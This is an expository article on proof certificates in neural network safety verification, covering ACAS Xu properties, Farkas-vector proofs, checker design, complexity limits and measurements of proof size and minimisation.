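# Proof certificates and explanations in the safety verification of neural networks

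## Safety checks on neural networks and the records they produce

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove, by calculation, that a trained neural network obeys a stated rule, called a safety property, on every input in a given range. It covers the whole range at once, while testing checks only sample inputs. A verifier is a program that tries to prove the property or find an input that breaks it. Much of the interest comes from engineers who want to let networks control machines, or advise whoever controls them, and who first need evidence for certification.

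Every check ends in a verdict. Some checks also leave a record that another person or program can inspect, such as an input that breaks the rule or a proof that no such input exists. The outcome of the check determines what the record can contain, and a check can go wrong in more than one way.

### Networks, safety properties and ACAS Xu

A neural network passes numbers through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. Most work on verification concerns the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(x, 0). The unit is called active when the sum is positive, and it then passes the sum on unchanged. Otherwise it is called inactive and outputs zero. Once training has set the weights, the network is a fixed function from input numbers to output numbers, and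 one can ask mathematical questions about it.

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They then tried an array of 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. It has 300 ReLU units across six hidden layers. From five inputs (the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds), it calculates a score for each of five advisories (clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, used these networks to test a verifier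 that could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier tools could. Earlier certification work had simulated 1.5 million encounters, but no number of simulations can rule out a fault at a point between those tested.

A safety property pairs a condition P on the input with a condition Q on the output. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) write it for a network f as "for every x, if P(x) holds then Q(f(x)) holds". In Property 3 of ACAS Xu, for example, P holds when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, with both aircraft at high speed. Q holds when "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

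The verifier looks for a violation, meaning an input x for which P(x) holds and Q(f(x)) does not. SAT (satisfiable) means that it found one, and UNSAT (unsatisfiable) means that none exists, so the property holds. Newcomers often find this confusing because UNSAT is the desired result. VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for verifiers, uses the same convention. Its specification files define counterexamples, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

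Katz and colleagues tried ten properties on the ACAS Xu networks. Five of them cover the range of outcomes:

| Property | Requirement | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: the score for clear of conflict stays at or below 1,500 | UNSAT on 41 networks, timeout on 4 |
| 2 | Same situation: clear of conflict never has the worst score | UNSAT on 1 network, SAT on 35 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: clear of conflict never has the best score | UNSAT on all 42 networks tried |
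| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | Timeout on the 1 network tried |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left: clear of conflict or weak left again | SAT on the 1 network tried |

### How a verifier searches

Most of what a network computes is linear. The sum entering each unit is given by a linear equation in the previous layer's values, and the bounds in a typical safety property are linear inequalities. Linear programming can decide whether a set of such constraints has a common solution, and the usual algorithm for it, the simplex method, is fast in practice. ReLU cannot be expressed as a set of linear constraints because its graph bends at zero, but the graph is a straight line on either side of the bend. A verifier can therefore use a case split, which divides the problem into one case where a particular unit is active and its output equals its input,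 and another where the unit is inactive and its output is zero.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) gives an example network small enough to verify by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1. The first ReLU unit receives x₁ − x₂. The second receives −2 times the first unit's output, and its own output is the network's output y. The problem is to determine whether y can lie between 0.25 and 0.5. If the first unit is inactive, x₁ − x₂ is at most 0, but the input ranges make it at least 1, so this case is impossible. If the first unit is active, its output is at least 1, so the second unit's input is at most −2. The second unit can't then be active, because that would require an input of at least 0. If it is inactive, y is 0, which is outside the target range. Every case ends in a contradiction, so the answer is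 UNSAT.

Splitting on every unit is impractical for a real network, because n units give up to 2ⁿ cases and an ACAS Xu network has 300 units. Katz and colleagues proved the problem NP-complete, so no one expects to find a fast method that always works. Their proof encodes logical formulas as networks. For example, the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)) needs a single ReLU and computes "at least one of these three is true". With enough such pieces, a network can encode any formula of a standard hard type.

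Bound propagation avoids much of the splitting by computing, layer by layer, a range that each unit's value cannot leave. In the toy network, x₁ − x₂ lies between 1 and 4, so the first unit is active. The second then receives something between −8 and −2, so it is inactive and y is 0, which settles the question without any splitting. On ACAS Xu, Katz and colleagues found that once the verifier had split on about a tenth of the units, tighter bounds often fixed all the rest. The computed ranges are usually too wide and include values that the network never produces. If the output's range lies inside the allowed region, the property holds, but if it extends outside, the property may or may not hold.

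Branch and bound combines the two ideas. The verifier computes bounds for the whole input range. If they are too loose, it divides the problem, either by cutting the input range or by splitting on a ReLU unit. It then computes tighter bounds for each piece and drops the pieces it has shown to be safe. The winner of VNN-COMP 2025, α,β-CROWN, works this way on graphics processors. Another entrant, NNV, first simulates sample inputs to try to find a counterexample quickly, then uses a coarse approximation, then finer ones, and finally an exact analysis if that is computationally feasible. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on the latest edition of the competition in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

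A verifier is sound if it never gives a wrong answer, and complete if, given enough time, it always arrives at SAT or UNSAT. Katz and colleagues proved that Reluplex is both, but their proofs apply to the algorithm with exact arithmetic. Their program used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds, because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps of a certain kind and rebuilt its equations when the error passed one millionth. Katz and colleagues say that this raises confidence in the program's soundness but does not guarantee it.

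### What "the check failed" can mean

When a network violates a property, the verifier returns SAT with a counterexample, which anyone can check by running it through the network. For property 8, the counterexample was an input for which the network's output differed from that of the lookup table it was meant to replace. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and the remedy was to retrain the network. A violation is not always dangerous, however: property 2 was violated on 35 networks, but on reflection their behaviour was judged acceptable and the property too strict.

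A verifier often reaches no verdict, because it runs out of time or its approximation is too coarse. Property 7 allowed almost any distance, angle and speed, and the search did not finish. The published result is just "timeout", which does not show whether the network was safe. But a search that stops early has usually settled some pieces of the problem and left others open. A verifier could save a list of these pieces, with the best bounds it reached on each open one, so that an engineer would know which part of the input range still lacks a proof.

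The verifier itself can also be wrong. Running the alleged counterexample through the network exposes a false SAT. A false UNSAT is worse because it looks the same as a successful verification. Isac and colleagues point to several known errors in neural network verifiers, and more mature tools have errors too. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) found soundness defects in five general-purpose solvers, including the widely used z3, and in three of the programs meant to check solvers' proofs. Catching a false UNSAT requires a proof certificate, a data object that the verifier writes and that a simpler program, the proof checker, can confirm or reject. The record of this kind of failure is a rejected certificate, ideally with the step that failed. The property may still be true after a rejection, because a proof with a faulty step can have a true conclusion. Philipp also allows for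 checkers that reject correct certificates.

When a network controls a machine through repeated actions, safety depends on the whole sequence of events. Engineers then look for a control certificate, which is a function of the machine's state, or a set of states, whose properties imply that the machine stays safe. The classic example is the Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that proves a system is stable around a resting point. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) gives a general description of such certificates, in which proof rules set conditions on the function, and finding a function that meets them proves the specification. If a candidate function breaks a condition at some state, that state is recorded as the counterexample. It rules out the candidate but doesn't show that the machine is unsafe, because a different function might meet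 the conditions.

A toy example in Komendantskaya (2025), *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, illustrates the difference. A network controls the braking of a car that follows another car. The proof that they never collide relies on the network braking at least as hard as a fixed strength B whenever the gap is larger than v²/2B, where v is the closing speed. A network that braked gently when the gap was a kilometre would break this condition even though no collision was imminent.

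### Where proof certificates come from

Proof certificates are older than neural network verification. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes how an operating system can safely run untrusted code by requiring it to come with a formal proof that it obeys a published safety policy. For the test programs, which filtered network traffic, the proof had to be checked only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds. This approach became known as proof-carrying code. Its advantage, Necula explains in *Proof-Carrying Code*, is that the receiver has to trust only the policy and a simple validator. SAT solvers, which decide whether a formula of true-or-false variables can be true, use a similar method called proof logging, in which the solver records its reasoning and a separate checker verifies it. The annual SAT Competition has required such proofs in its tracks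 for unsatisfiable formulas since 2013, and its *Certified UNSAT* (2020) extended the requirement to all main-track participants. Proof logging has been harder for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which add arithmetic and other mathematics to the logic, because richer reasoning needs a richer proof language. Bjørner, Heule and colleagues observe in *Certifying Algorithms for Automated Reasoning*, the report of a 2025 seminar, that in some SMT proof systems it is hard even to tell whether the rules are consistent. None of the five tracks of SMT-COMP 2026, the corresponding contest, is for proofs. Isac and colleagues brought certificates to neural network verification in 2022, when, to their knowledge, no neural network verifier could produce them. The evidence is checked instead of the verifier, Komendantskaya explains, because a mature verifier is a large library for several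 platforms, and proving all of it correct is close to infeasible.

### What a record can tell its reader

Someone reading the record of a safety check may want to know whether the verdict is right, where the violation is, or why the network behaves as it does. Evidence that answers one of these questions may be useless for another.

Running a counterexample through the network confirms the verdict, and the counterexample itself shows one input where the property fails. For some networks, NNV can compute the complete set of violating inputs, which is far more informative. A series of checks can also narrow down how far a point is from the nearest violation. Katz and colleagues took a point in the input space of one ACAS Xu network and asked whether the advisory could change if no input number moved by more than δ. For one such point the answer was SAT at δ = 0.05 and UNSAT at δ = 0.025, so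 the nearest change of advisory lies somewhere between those distances. The UNSAT result is as useful as the SAT result, but unlike the SAT result, it needs a certificate before a sceptic should accept it.

A counterexample does not explain why the network behaves as it does. For property 2, the verifier returned inputs on which clear of conflict had the worst score, although the intruder was far away and slow. Katz and colleagues attribute this to the networks' strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, whatever it was. People who knew the system supplied that explanation, which the five input numbers do not contain.

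Verification of ordinary software has standard certificates for alarms as well as proofs, and Dirk Beyer told the seminar that engineers can explore them with separate tools to understand the cause of a bug. These certificates can point to a line of code or a named variable. A neural network has neither, and it may spread a single piece of information over many units. Explanations are also hard to check. In constraint programming, which is related to SAT solving, solvers have long been able to produce "explanations" for their conclusions, but Bjørner and colleagues consider these unsatisfactory as proofs because no simple checker can efficiently confirm that the stated reasons are correct.

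A program can check proof certificates, and most of them show that no violation exists. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains that when a violation exists (SAT), the violating input is already an efficient proof, while a result of no violation (UNSAT) requires a purpose-built certificate. An engineer therefore has a proof certificate, in the usual sense of the term, only when there is no violation to explain.

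Bjørner and colleagues call proof logging a stepping stone towards explainability because a proof shows in a mathematical sense why an answer is correct. That is fair, but the proof explains the answer in terms of constraints. Reluplex needed 52,080 case splits to establish property 3 on 42 networks, about 1,240 per network, and a certificate that followed the same search would show which bounds and equations contradict one another in each case. A program can check this easily, but a person hoping to learn how the network recognises an oncoming aircraft would probably give up early. The certificate consists of a tree of case splits with a short piece of arithmetic at the end of each branch, and it lets people believe an UNSAT verdict without trusting the verifier.

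## Theory: how a proof shows that no violation exists

At the end of a branch in the proof tree, the verifier has assumed enough units active or inactive that the remaining linear constraints contradict one another. The proof of that contradiction is a list of numbers, one for each equation. The proof uses Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear constraints.

### A list of multipliers as a proof

Put every quantity in the verification question into one column of variables V: the network's inputs and outputs, and the value of each unit before and after its ReLU. The equations that connect them become the rows of a matrix A, so that AV = 0. Each variable also has a lower bound in l and an upper bound in u, either of which may be infinite. (The constants that units add to their sums fit as well. A constant becomes an extra variable whose two bounds are equal.) For constraints in this form, Isac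 and colleagues prove that exactly one of two things is true:

- Some V within its bounds satisfies AV = 0.
- Some vector w, with one entry per equation, makes wᵀAV negative for every V within its bounds.

The vector w is the Farkas vector. If some V within the bounds satisfied all the equations, then multiplying each equation by its entry in w and adding the results would give a total of zero, because every equation has zero on its right-hand side. But w makes the total negative for every V within the bounds, so no such V exists.

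A single calculation checks the condition for every V. The total has the form c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ, where the x's are the variables in V. It is largest when each variable with a positive coefficient is at its upper bound and each variable with a negative coefficient is at its lower bound. If this largest value is below zero, the proof is valid. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* states the lemma directly as this test. Any variable with a nonzero coefficient must have a finite value for the bound used in the calculation.

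Entries of w can be negative because an equation stays true when multiplied by any number. An inequality can take only positive multipliers, because a negative one reverses it. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025) state a more general version of the lemma in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, with separate lists of multipliers for equations and inequalities. The version with bounds on V doesn't need to list multipliers for the inequalities, because the sign of each coefficient determines which bound to use and its size determines what to multiply that bound by.

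Trust depends only on the easy half of the lemma, which says that if w passes the test, there is no solution. Desmartin and colleagues proved this half by machine. The harder half says that a suitable w exists whenever there is no solution. As V ranges over all the values its bounds allow, AV traces out a convex shape. If that shape misses the origin, a flat plane fits between the two, and w is the direction perpendicular to the plane. So with exact arithmetic, a verifier can record any genuine contradiction it finds among linear constraints.

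### How the simplex method builds the vector

The toy network from the previous section makes a good running example. Call its two ReLU units v₁ and v₂, and write b for a unit's input and f for its output. The query asks whether y can lie in [0.25, 0.5] when x₁ is in [2, 3] and x₂ is in [−1, 1]. The linear part has three rows, and assuming a unit active adds another:

| Row | Equation | Present when |
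|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ − x₂ − b₁ = 0 | always |
| 2 | −2f₁ − b₂ = 0 | always |
| 3 | f₂ − y = 0 | always |
| 4 | b₁ − f₁ = 0 | v₁ active |
| 5 | b₂ − f₂ = 0 | v₂ active |

The simplex method keeps a set of equations, each expressing one variable in terms of others, and a current value for every variable. The values always satisfy the equations but may violate some of the bounds. At each step, the method picks a variable that is out of bounds and rearranges the equations so that it can move that variable back by adjusting another one. It returns UNSAT when no such adjustment is possible.

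Suppose the verifier has assumed both units active, so b₂ must be at least 0. Simplex arrives at b₂ = −2x₁ + 2x₂, where x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, so b₂ = −2. To raise b₂, it would have to lower x₁ or raise x₂, but x₁ is already at its lower bound and x₂ at its upper bound. The equation and these bounds therefore prove that b₂ cannot reach 0. Simplex only multiplies equations by numbers and adds them together, so each equation it reaches is a combination of the original rows. Isac and colleagues write this one as −2 times row 1, plus row 2, minus 2 times row 4, which gives the vector of multipliers (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0).

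Recovering the multipliers takes almost no extra computation. Each original row gets a marker variable with coefficient 1 that appears in no other row. The coefficients of the marker variables in any later equation are then the multipliers that produced it, no matter how often simplex rearranges the equations.

Modern verifiers complicate this because they tighten bounds as they run, and each new bound can lead to others. One run may involve many thousands of tightenings, many of which play no part in the final contradiction, so storing a proof for each would waste a lot of memory. Isac and colleagues instead store two vectors per variable, one to justify its current lower bound and one to justify its current upper bound. These vectors refer only to "ground bounds", which come from the original query or from case splits. The storage needed is therefore proportional to the number of variables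 times the number of equations, regardless of the number of tightenings.

Write L(x) and U(x) for the vectors behind the lower and upper bounds of x. All of them start as zero. When an equation xᵢ = Σ cⱼxⱼ gives a better upper bound for xᵢ, the verifier sets

U(xᵢ) = Σ cⱼU(xⱼ) over positive cⱼ + Σ cⱼL(xⱼ) over negative cⱼ + the multipliers of the equation itself.

The rule for lower bounds swaps U and L. With both units active, three tightenings are enough:

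| Equation used | New bound | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | b₁ ≥ 2 − 1 = 1 | L(b₁) = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Row 4 | f₁ ≥ 1 | L(f₁) = L(b₁) + (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) = (1, 0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Row 2 | b₂ ≤ −2 | U(b₂) = −2L(f₁) + (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) = (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0) |

Now b₂ has an upper bound of −2 and a lower bound of 0. Whenever a variable's upper bound is below its lower bound, U minus L is a Farkas vector for the contradiction. The lower bound here is a ground bound from the case split, so L(b₂) is the zero vector and the Farkas vector is (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0), the same as the one from the stuck equation.

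When the verifier splits the problem, both halves keep the existing vectors. These remain valid because a split can only tighten the ground bounds. An old vector may then prove a tighter bound than the one on record, which does no harm.

### Lemmas for bounds that come from a ReLU

Some tightenings use the ReLU itself, and a Farkas vector generally can't justify those. For example, if a unit's input b is at most −1 before any split on that unit, its output f must be 0. The linear rows still allow b = −1 with f = 5, because only the ReLU forbids this pair, and the ReLU isn't a row of A. Any combination of the rows holds wherever the rows hold, so no choice of multipliers can exclude the pair.

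The verifier therefore records such a step as a lemma. A lemma contains a bound that the verifier already has, a Farkas vector that proves it, the new bound, and the rule that leads from one to the other. Once the lemma is in place, later vectors can use the new bound as a ground bound. Isac and colleagues support five rules for f = ReLU(b):

| Known bound | New bound |
|---|---|
| f has a positive lower bound | b has the same lower bound |
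| b has a positive lower bound | f has the same lower bound |
| f has any upper bound | b has the same upper bound |
| b has an upper bound of 0 or less | f is at most 0 |
| b has a positive upper bound | f has the same upper bound |

The third rule is a borderline case because it follows from b ≤ f, which is linear and true in both phases. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* adds an auxiliary variable a = f − b for each ReLU, with a lower bound of 0, which should be enough to turn the third rule into ordinary row arithmetic. The variable also lets a split change only bounds (a ≤ 0 makes the unit active), so it never has to add a row.

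The verifier and the checker must use the same list of rules, fixed in advance, so the list is part of the trusted base. A small mistake in it could let a verifier "prove" that an unsafe network is safe. For example, if the fifth rule lacked the word "positive", a unit with b ≤ −1 would get the bound f ≤ −1. Since a ReLU output is never negative, the proof would reach a contradiction even if a violation existed.

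Bound propagation settled the toy query without any splits, and these rules express that argument in a form another program can check. The proof is a single node with two lemmas (f₁ ≥ 1 by the second rule and f₂ ≤ 0 by the fourth) and one Farkas vector, which selects row 3.

### The toy proof with case splits

A verifier that doesn't use ReLU rules has to split first on v₁ and then, in the half where v₁ is active, on v₂, which gives a tree with three leaves.

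If v₁ is inactive, then b₁ ≤ 0 and f₁ = 0. Only rows 1 to 3 are present, and the leaf holds the vector (−1, 0, 0), which reverses the signs of row 1 to give −x₁ + x₂ + b₁. This expression must equal 0, but its largest possible value is −2 + 1 + 0 = −1, so this case is impossible.

If v₁ is active and v₂ is inactive, then f₂ = 0. The vector (0, 0, 1, 0) picks out row 3, f₂ − y, which is at most 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. (Isac and colleagues just write the symbol f₂ at this leaf, because their version of the query already includes f₂ ≥ 0.25, so the variable's own bounds clash.)

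If both units are active, then b₂ ≥ 0 and all five rows are present. The vector is (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0):

| Row | Multiplier | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2b₁ |
| 2 | 1 | −2f₁ − b₂ |
| 3 | 0 | none |
| 4 | −2 | −2b₁ + 2f₁ |
| 5 | 0 | none |
| Total | | −2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂ |

Both b₁ and f₁ cancel, so it doesn't matter that they have no upper bound in this case. The total is at most −2·2 + 2·1 − 0 = −2, but it must be 0. The proof holds at all three leaves, so the query is UNSAT.

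From the original ranges, the three leaves use only the limits x₁ ≥ 2, x₂ ≤ 1 and y ≥ 0.25, not x₁ ≤ 3, x₂ ≥ −1 or y ≤ 0.5. The same certificate therefore shows that y stays below 0.25 whenever x₁ ≥ 2 and x₂ ≤ 1. Every total would still be negative if the lower limit on x₁ dropped from 2 to any value above 1.

### What the checker does

The checker starts with the query and the certificate and has no need to know how the verifier searched. It works through the tree from the root, one branch at a time:

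1. It reads the query and confirms that the equations, bounds and ReLU constraints at the root of the tree match it.
2. At each split, it confirms that the two children are the active and inactive phases of a ReLU that occurs in the query. It then updates its own list of equations and bounds for each child.
3. At each lemma, it confirms that the Farkas vector proves the known bound and that the rule is on the agreed list and gives the new bound.
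4. At each leaf, it multiplies the rows by the vector, adds them up, and confirms that the largest possible total is negative.

Desmartin and colleagues express most of this as a short recursive function. A leaf is valid if its vector passes the Farkas test, and a split is valid if it matches a ReLU and both of its children are valid. The two children cover every case because any number b is at most 0 or at least 0. They overlap at b = 0, which is harmless.

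Changing the output range in the toy query to [0, 0.5] makes the query SAT, because the network outputs 0 on every allowed input. If a faulty verifier still submitted the old certificate, the leaf with v₁ inactive and the leaf with both units active would pass, because neither uses the range of y. At the remaining leaf, the upper bound on f₂ − y would be 0, which isn't negative, so the checker would reject the proof. If the certificate left this leaf out, it would contain no arithmetic errors, and only the check on splits would catch the omission.

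None of these steps involves searching, and the arithmetic needs no division, which makes it more numerically stable. Isac and colleagues propose trusting the checker for these reasons. But the checker has to visit the whole tree, so its work grows with the size of the certificate.

### Why a violation has a short proof and safety may not

Complexity theory explains why SAT and UNSAT answers need such different records. A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check quickly, and to coNP if every "no" does. A proof is short if its length grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the question, which here is the network plus the property. The question of whether a violation exists is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest in NP. Whether the network is safe is the same question with the answers swapped, so it is coNP-complete.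 *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) traces both facts to a 1985 theorem by Eduardo Sontag about logical statements that involve only addition and comparison of real numbers.

A violation can be proved by giving the network's activation pattern on a violating input, which takes one bit per unit to record which units are active. Once the pattern is fixed, only a linear program remains, and a computer can solve that in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange (2022) used this proof in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* to repair a gap in the 2017 argument of Katz and colleagues, which used the violating input itself as the short proof. Inputs are real numbers, and the earlier argument did not limit how many digits a violating input might need. A violating input short enough to write down does exist, because any linear program with rational coefficients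 that has a solution also has one of limited length.

An UNSAT proof has to deal with every pattern. If every UNSAT answer had a short certificate that a program could check quickly, safety would be in NP. Because safety is coNP-complete, every other problem in coNP would also be in NP, and the two classes would be equal. Whether NP = coNP is a major open problem, and Isac and colleagues point out that short proofs for every UNSAT case might be impossible. The same argument applies to any format with a fast checker, so replacing trees with another format wouldn't avoid it. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) describes how the size of a proof tree from Marabou, the verifier that Isac and colleagues extended, depends heavily on the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of units.

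All of this assumes that the weights are known numbers. If they are uncertain, perhaps because radiation may flip bits in memory, each unit multiplies unknown weights by unknown inputs, so the equations are no longer linear and Farkas' lemma doesn't apply. Wurm shows that finding a violation is then as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This is true even for networks without ReLUs, for which the problem is easy when the weights are known.

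### What the theory leaves open for typical networks

The NP and coNP argument is about the worst case over all networks and properties. It doesn't show that any particular trained network needs a long proof, and the toy network doesn't need one. Verification is also tractable for some classes of networks. For example, the repaired argument of Sälzer and Lange directly implies that if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit, one can verify the network in polynomial time by trying every activation pattern.

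Networks with few inputs and few layers form a less obvious class. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions, on each of which it is linear. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) show how to list these regions and check each with a linear program. For a network with d inputs, h hidden layers and at most n units per layer, the time grows roughly as n to the power h × d, which is polynomial in n when d and h are fixed. A certificate could list the same regions, with a Farkas vector for each. They also show that no method can do essentially better in general, assuming a standard conjecture about how long it takes to solve logical formulas.

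This bound is a weak guarantee for real systems. For an ACAS Xu network, with d = 5, h = 6 and n = 50, it is about 50³⁰, or 10⁵¹, which is far less than the number of possible activation patterns (about 10⁹⁰) but still too large to be practical. Yet Reluplex established property 3 with little more than a thousand splits per network, so for that property at least, the networks were far easier to verify than the bound suggests.

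*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a mathematical argument that adding a little randomness to a network's weights does not remove the hard cases. The proof turns a logical formula with m clauses into a network with one hidden layer. If the formula is satisfiable, the network's highest output is above a threshold by m/60. If every assignment breaks at least a tenth of the clauses, the highest output is below the threshold by at least m/60. Random noise of about 0.0005 on every weight shifts the output by an amount that grows with m, but more slowly than the margin, so the right answer stays the same with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−m/8). A verifier that was always correct and fast on average after such noise, whatever the starting network, would therefore give a fast randomised method for every problem in NP, which researchers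 generally consider implausible. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

These results limit the running time of verifiers but not necessarily the length of proofs, since a short proof can still be very hard to find. The closest results on length come from integer programming, where branch and bound also produces trees and a split on a ReLU corresponds to branching on a 0-1 variable. *Lower Bounds on the Size of General Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2021) describes some integer programs for which every tree that branches on single variables is exponentially large, although more flexible branching solves them with small trees. It also describes certain classes of random integer programs for which even single-variable branching gives trees of polynomial size with good probability.

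More flexible branching doesn't always avoid long proofs either. In *Sub-Exponential Lower Bounds for Branch-and-Bound with General Disjunctions via Interpolation*, Gläser and Pfetsch (2023) show that a family of integer programs requires very large trees even when each branch can test a combination of variables. The same is true, with high probability, of random logical formulas of a certain kind. Their result doesn't depend on whether NP equals coNP, because it concerns one specific form of proof. But trained networks are neither random formulas nor random integer programs, and it is hard to say which they resemble more. For now, finding out how long proofs are for networks that people want to use requires producing some and measuring them.

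### What a leaf offers someone looking for reasons

A leaf contains a kind of reason. The non-zero multipliers show which equations take part in the contradiction, and the signs of the coefficients in the total show which bounds do. The splits above the leaf specify a combination of phases. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) treats such a combination as infeasible, meaning that no input consistent with those phases can satisfy the query.

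The list of phases can be longer than necessary. In the toy tree, the path to the middle leaf assumes that v₁ is active and v₂ is inactive, but the contradiction there uses only f₂ = 0 and y ≥ 0.25, so the phase of v₁ is irrelevant. Only the vector shows this, because the path lists both phases whether or not the contradiction uses them.

The vector can also include more than the proof needs. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* gives an example where the output is y = f₂ + 2f₃ and the query is whether y can be −1 or less. It can't, because ReLU outputs are never negative. Yet the example certificate contains two lemmas about inactive units and a vector that brings in f₁ and b₃. An analysis of the certificate shows that neither lemma is needed. Similarly, Desmartin and colleagues illustrate their format with a network whose output is 2f₂ − f₁, where the query is whether the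 output can be between 4 and 5. Their tree splits on the second unit, but the bounds in the query already limit f₂ to at most 1, so the output can't exceed 2 in either phase. A checker accepts any valid proof, even one with unnecessary steps, but an engineer who reads the certificate as an explanation could easily mistake those steps for the reason no violation exists.

Even a proof with nothing superfluous is a statement about numbered units. For the toy network, a person can translate it into ordinary language by saying that x₁ is always larger than x₂ by at least 1, which keeps v₁ active, and that v₁ then keeps v₂ switched off. This is possible because the network has only two units and each does something simple. In a certificate for ACAS Xu, the inputs and outputs would have meanings, because engineers defined them, but the hidden units would be identified only by their position in the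 network. A leaf might depend on a dozen of them being active, and the proof would be valid whether or not those units corresponded to anything an engineer would recognise, such as an aircraft approaching from the left.

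## Solver experiments: the cost, size and correctness of proofs

Since 2022, several groups have made verifiers produce proofs for real networks and measured the results. The proofs were long but manageable for networks with up to a few thousand units. A small fraction were faulty, and at least one faulty proof accompanied a wrong verdict.

### The first measurements, on ACAS Xu

Isac and colleagues added proof production to Marabou, a verifier that uses the simplex method, and ran it on the 45 ACAS Xu networks with four properties each. Marabou returned UNSAT for 113 of the 180 queries. The proof trees for those 113 queries had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, about 13,000 per query, and a separate checker tested the Farkas vector at every leaf.

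The checker rejected 77 leaves, about one in 19,000. They came from 16 queries. Most of these had only a few rejected leaves, but one had many. The checker accepted every leaf in the other 97 queries.

When a vector fails, either the verifier was wrong to call the case impossible, or it was right but produced a bad proof. Rounding errors can cause either. To find out which had happened, Isac and colleagues gave each of the 77 leaves to cvc5, a general-purpose SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic. It showed that all 77 cases were impossible, in less than 20 seconds each, so the UNSAT answers were right. General-purpose SMT solvers do very badly on whole networks, but by the time the search reaches a leaf, the case splits have already simplified the problem. Since cvc5 can also produce proofs, its proof of a leaf could replace the faulty vector.

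Producing the proofs slowed Marabou by 5.7% on average, and checking them took 66.5% less time on average than solving the queries. The real slowdown may be larger than 5.7%. Isac and colleagues had time to add proof support to only some of Marabou's many methods for tightening bounds, so they turned the rest off, and someone who switched from ordinary Marabou would lose those methods too. Marabou also simplifies each query before the search begins, and the proofs don't cover that step.

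### Working backwards from a contradiction

There is no way to tell in advance which lemmas a proof will need, so a verifier stores them all, which uses a lot of memory. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, an ACAS Xu proof contained about 302,000 vectors on average, counting both leaves and lemmas. With a limit of 16 gigabytes, 57 of the 180 queries ran out of memory.

The remedy is to start from each contradiction and trace what it depends on:

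1. Multiply out the Farkas vector at the leaf to get the total c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ.
2. For each variable with a positive coefficient, look up where its upper bound came from. For each variable with a negative coefficient, do the same for its lower bound. If the bound came from a lemma, mark that lemma as needed.
3. Repeat the process for the vector inside each marked lemma, looking only at lemmas that the verifier learned earlier. This restriction prevents circular reasoning.
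4. Once the verifier has finished with a part of the tree, delete the lemmas there that are still unmarked.

In the previous section's example, the output is y = f₂ + 2f₃ and the query is whether y can be −1 or less. The total at the only leaf is −f₁ + b₃ − 2f₂ − 4f₃ + 2y, which is at most −2. It uses five bounds, and only b₃ ≤ 0 came from a lemma. The analysis deletes the certificate's other lemma, f₂ ≤ 0, because the proof of b₃ ≤ 0 doesn't use it either.

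A further stage deletes more lemmas by letting the total rise, as long as it stays below zero. The total here is −2. Without its lemma, b₃ would go back to its original upper bound of 1 and the total would rise to −1, so the verifier can delete this lemma too. In general, it calculates how much each lemma lowers the total, then discards lemmas, starting with the one that contributes least, for as long as the total stays negative. A variant starts instead with the lemmas that depend on the most other lemmas, because deleting one of those may make many others unnecessary.

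These are the results for the variant, averaged over the queries that every method solved:

| Benchmark | Vectors per proof, before | After | Change in checking time | Change in verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 53,145 | −88% | +8% |
| CERSYVE (certificates for control systems) | 163,592 | 51,493 | −80% | +20% |
| CORA (image classifier) | 49,202 | 11,550 | −78% | +10% |
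| MaxLeaky (wine classifier) | 55,343 | 34,847 | −29% | −1% |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,027 | −66% | +7% |
| SafeNLP (text classifiers) | 55,067 | 10,063 | −84% | +8% |

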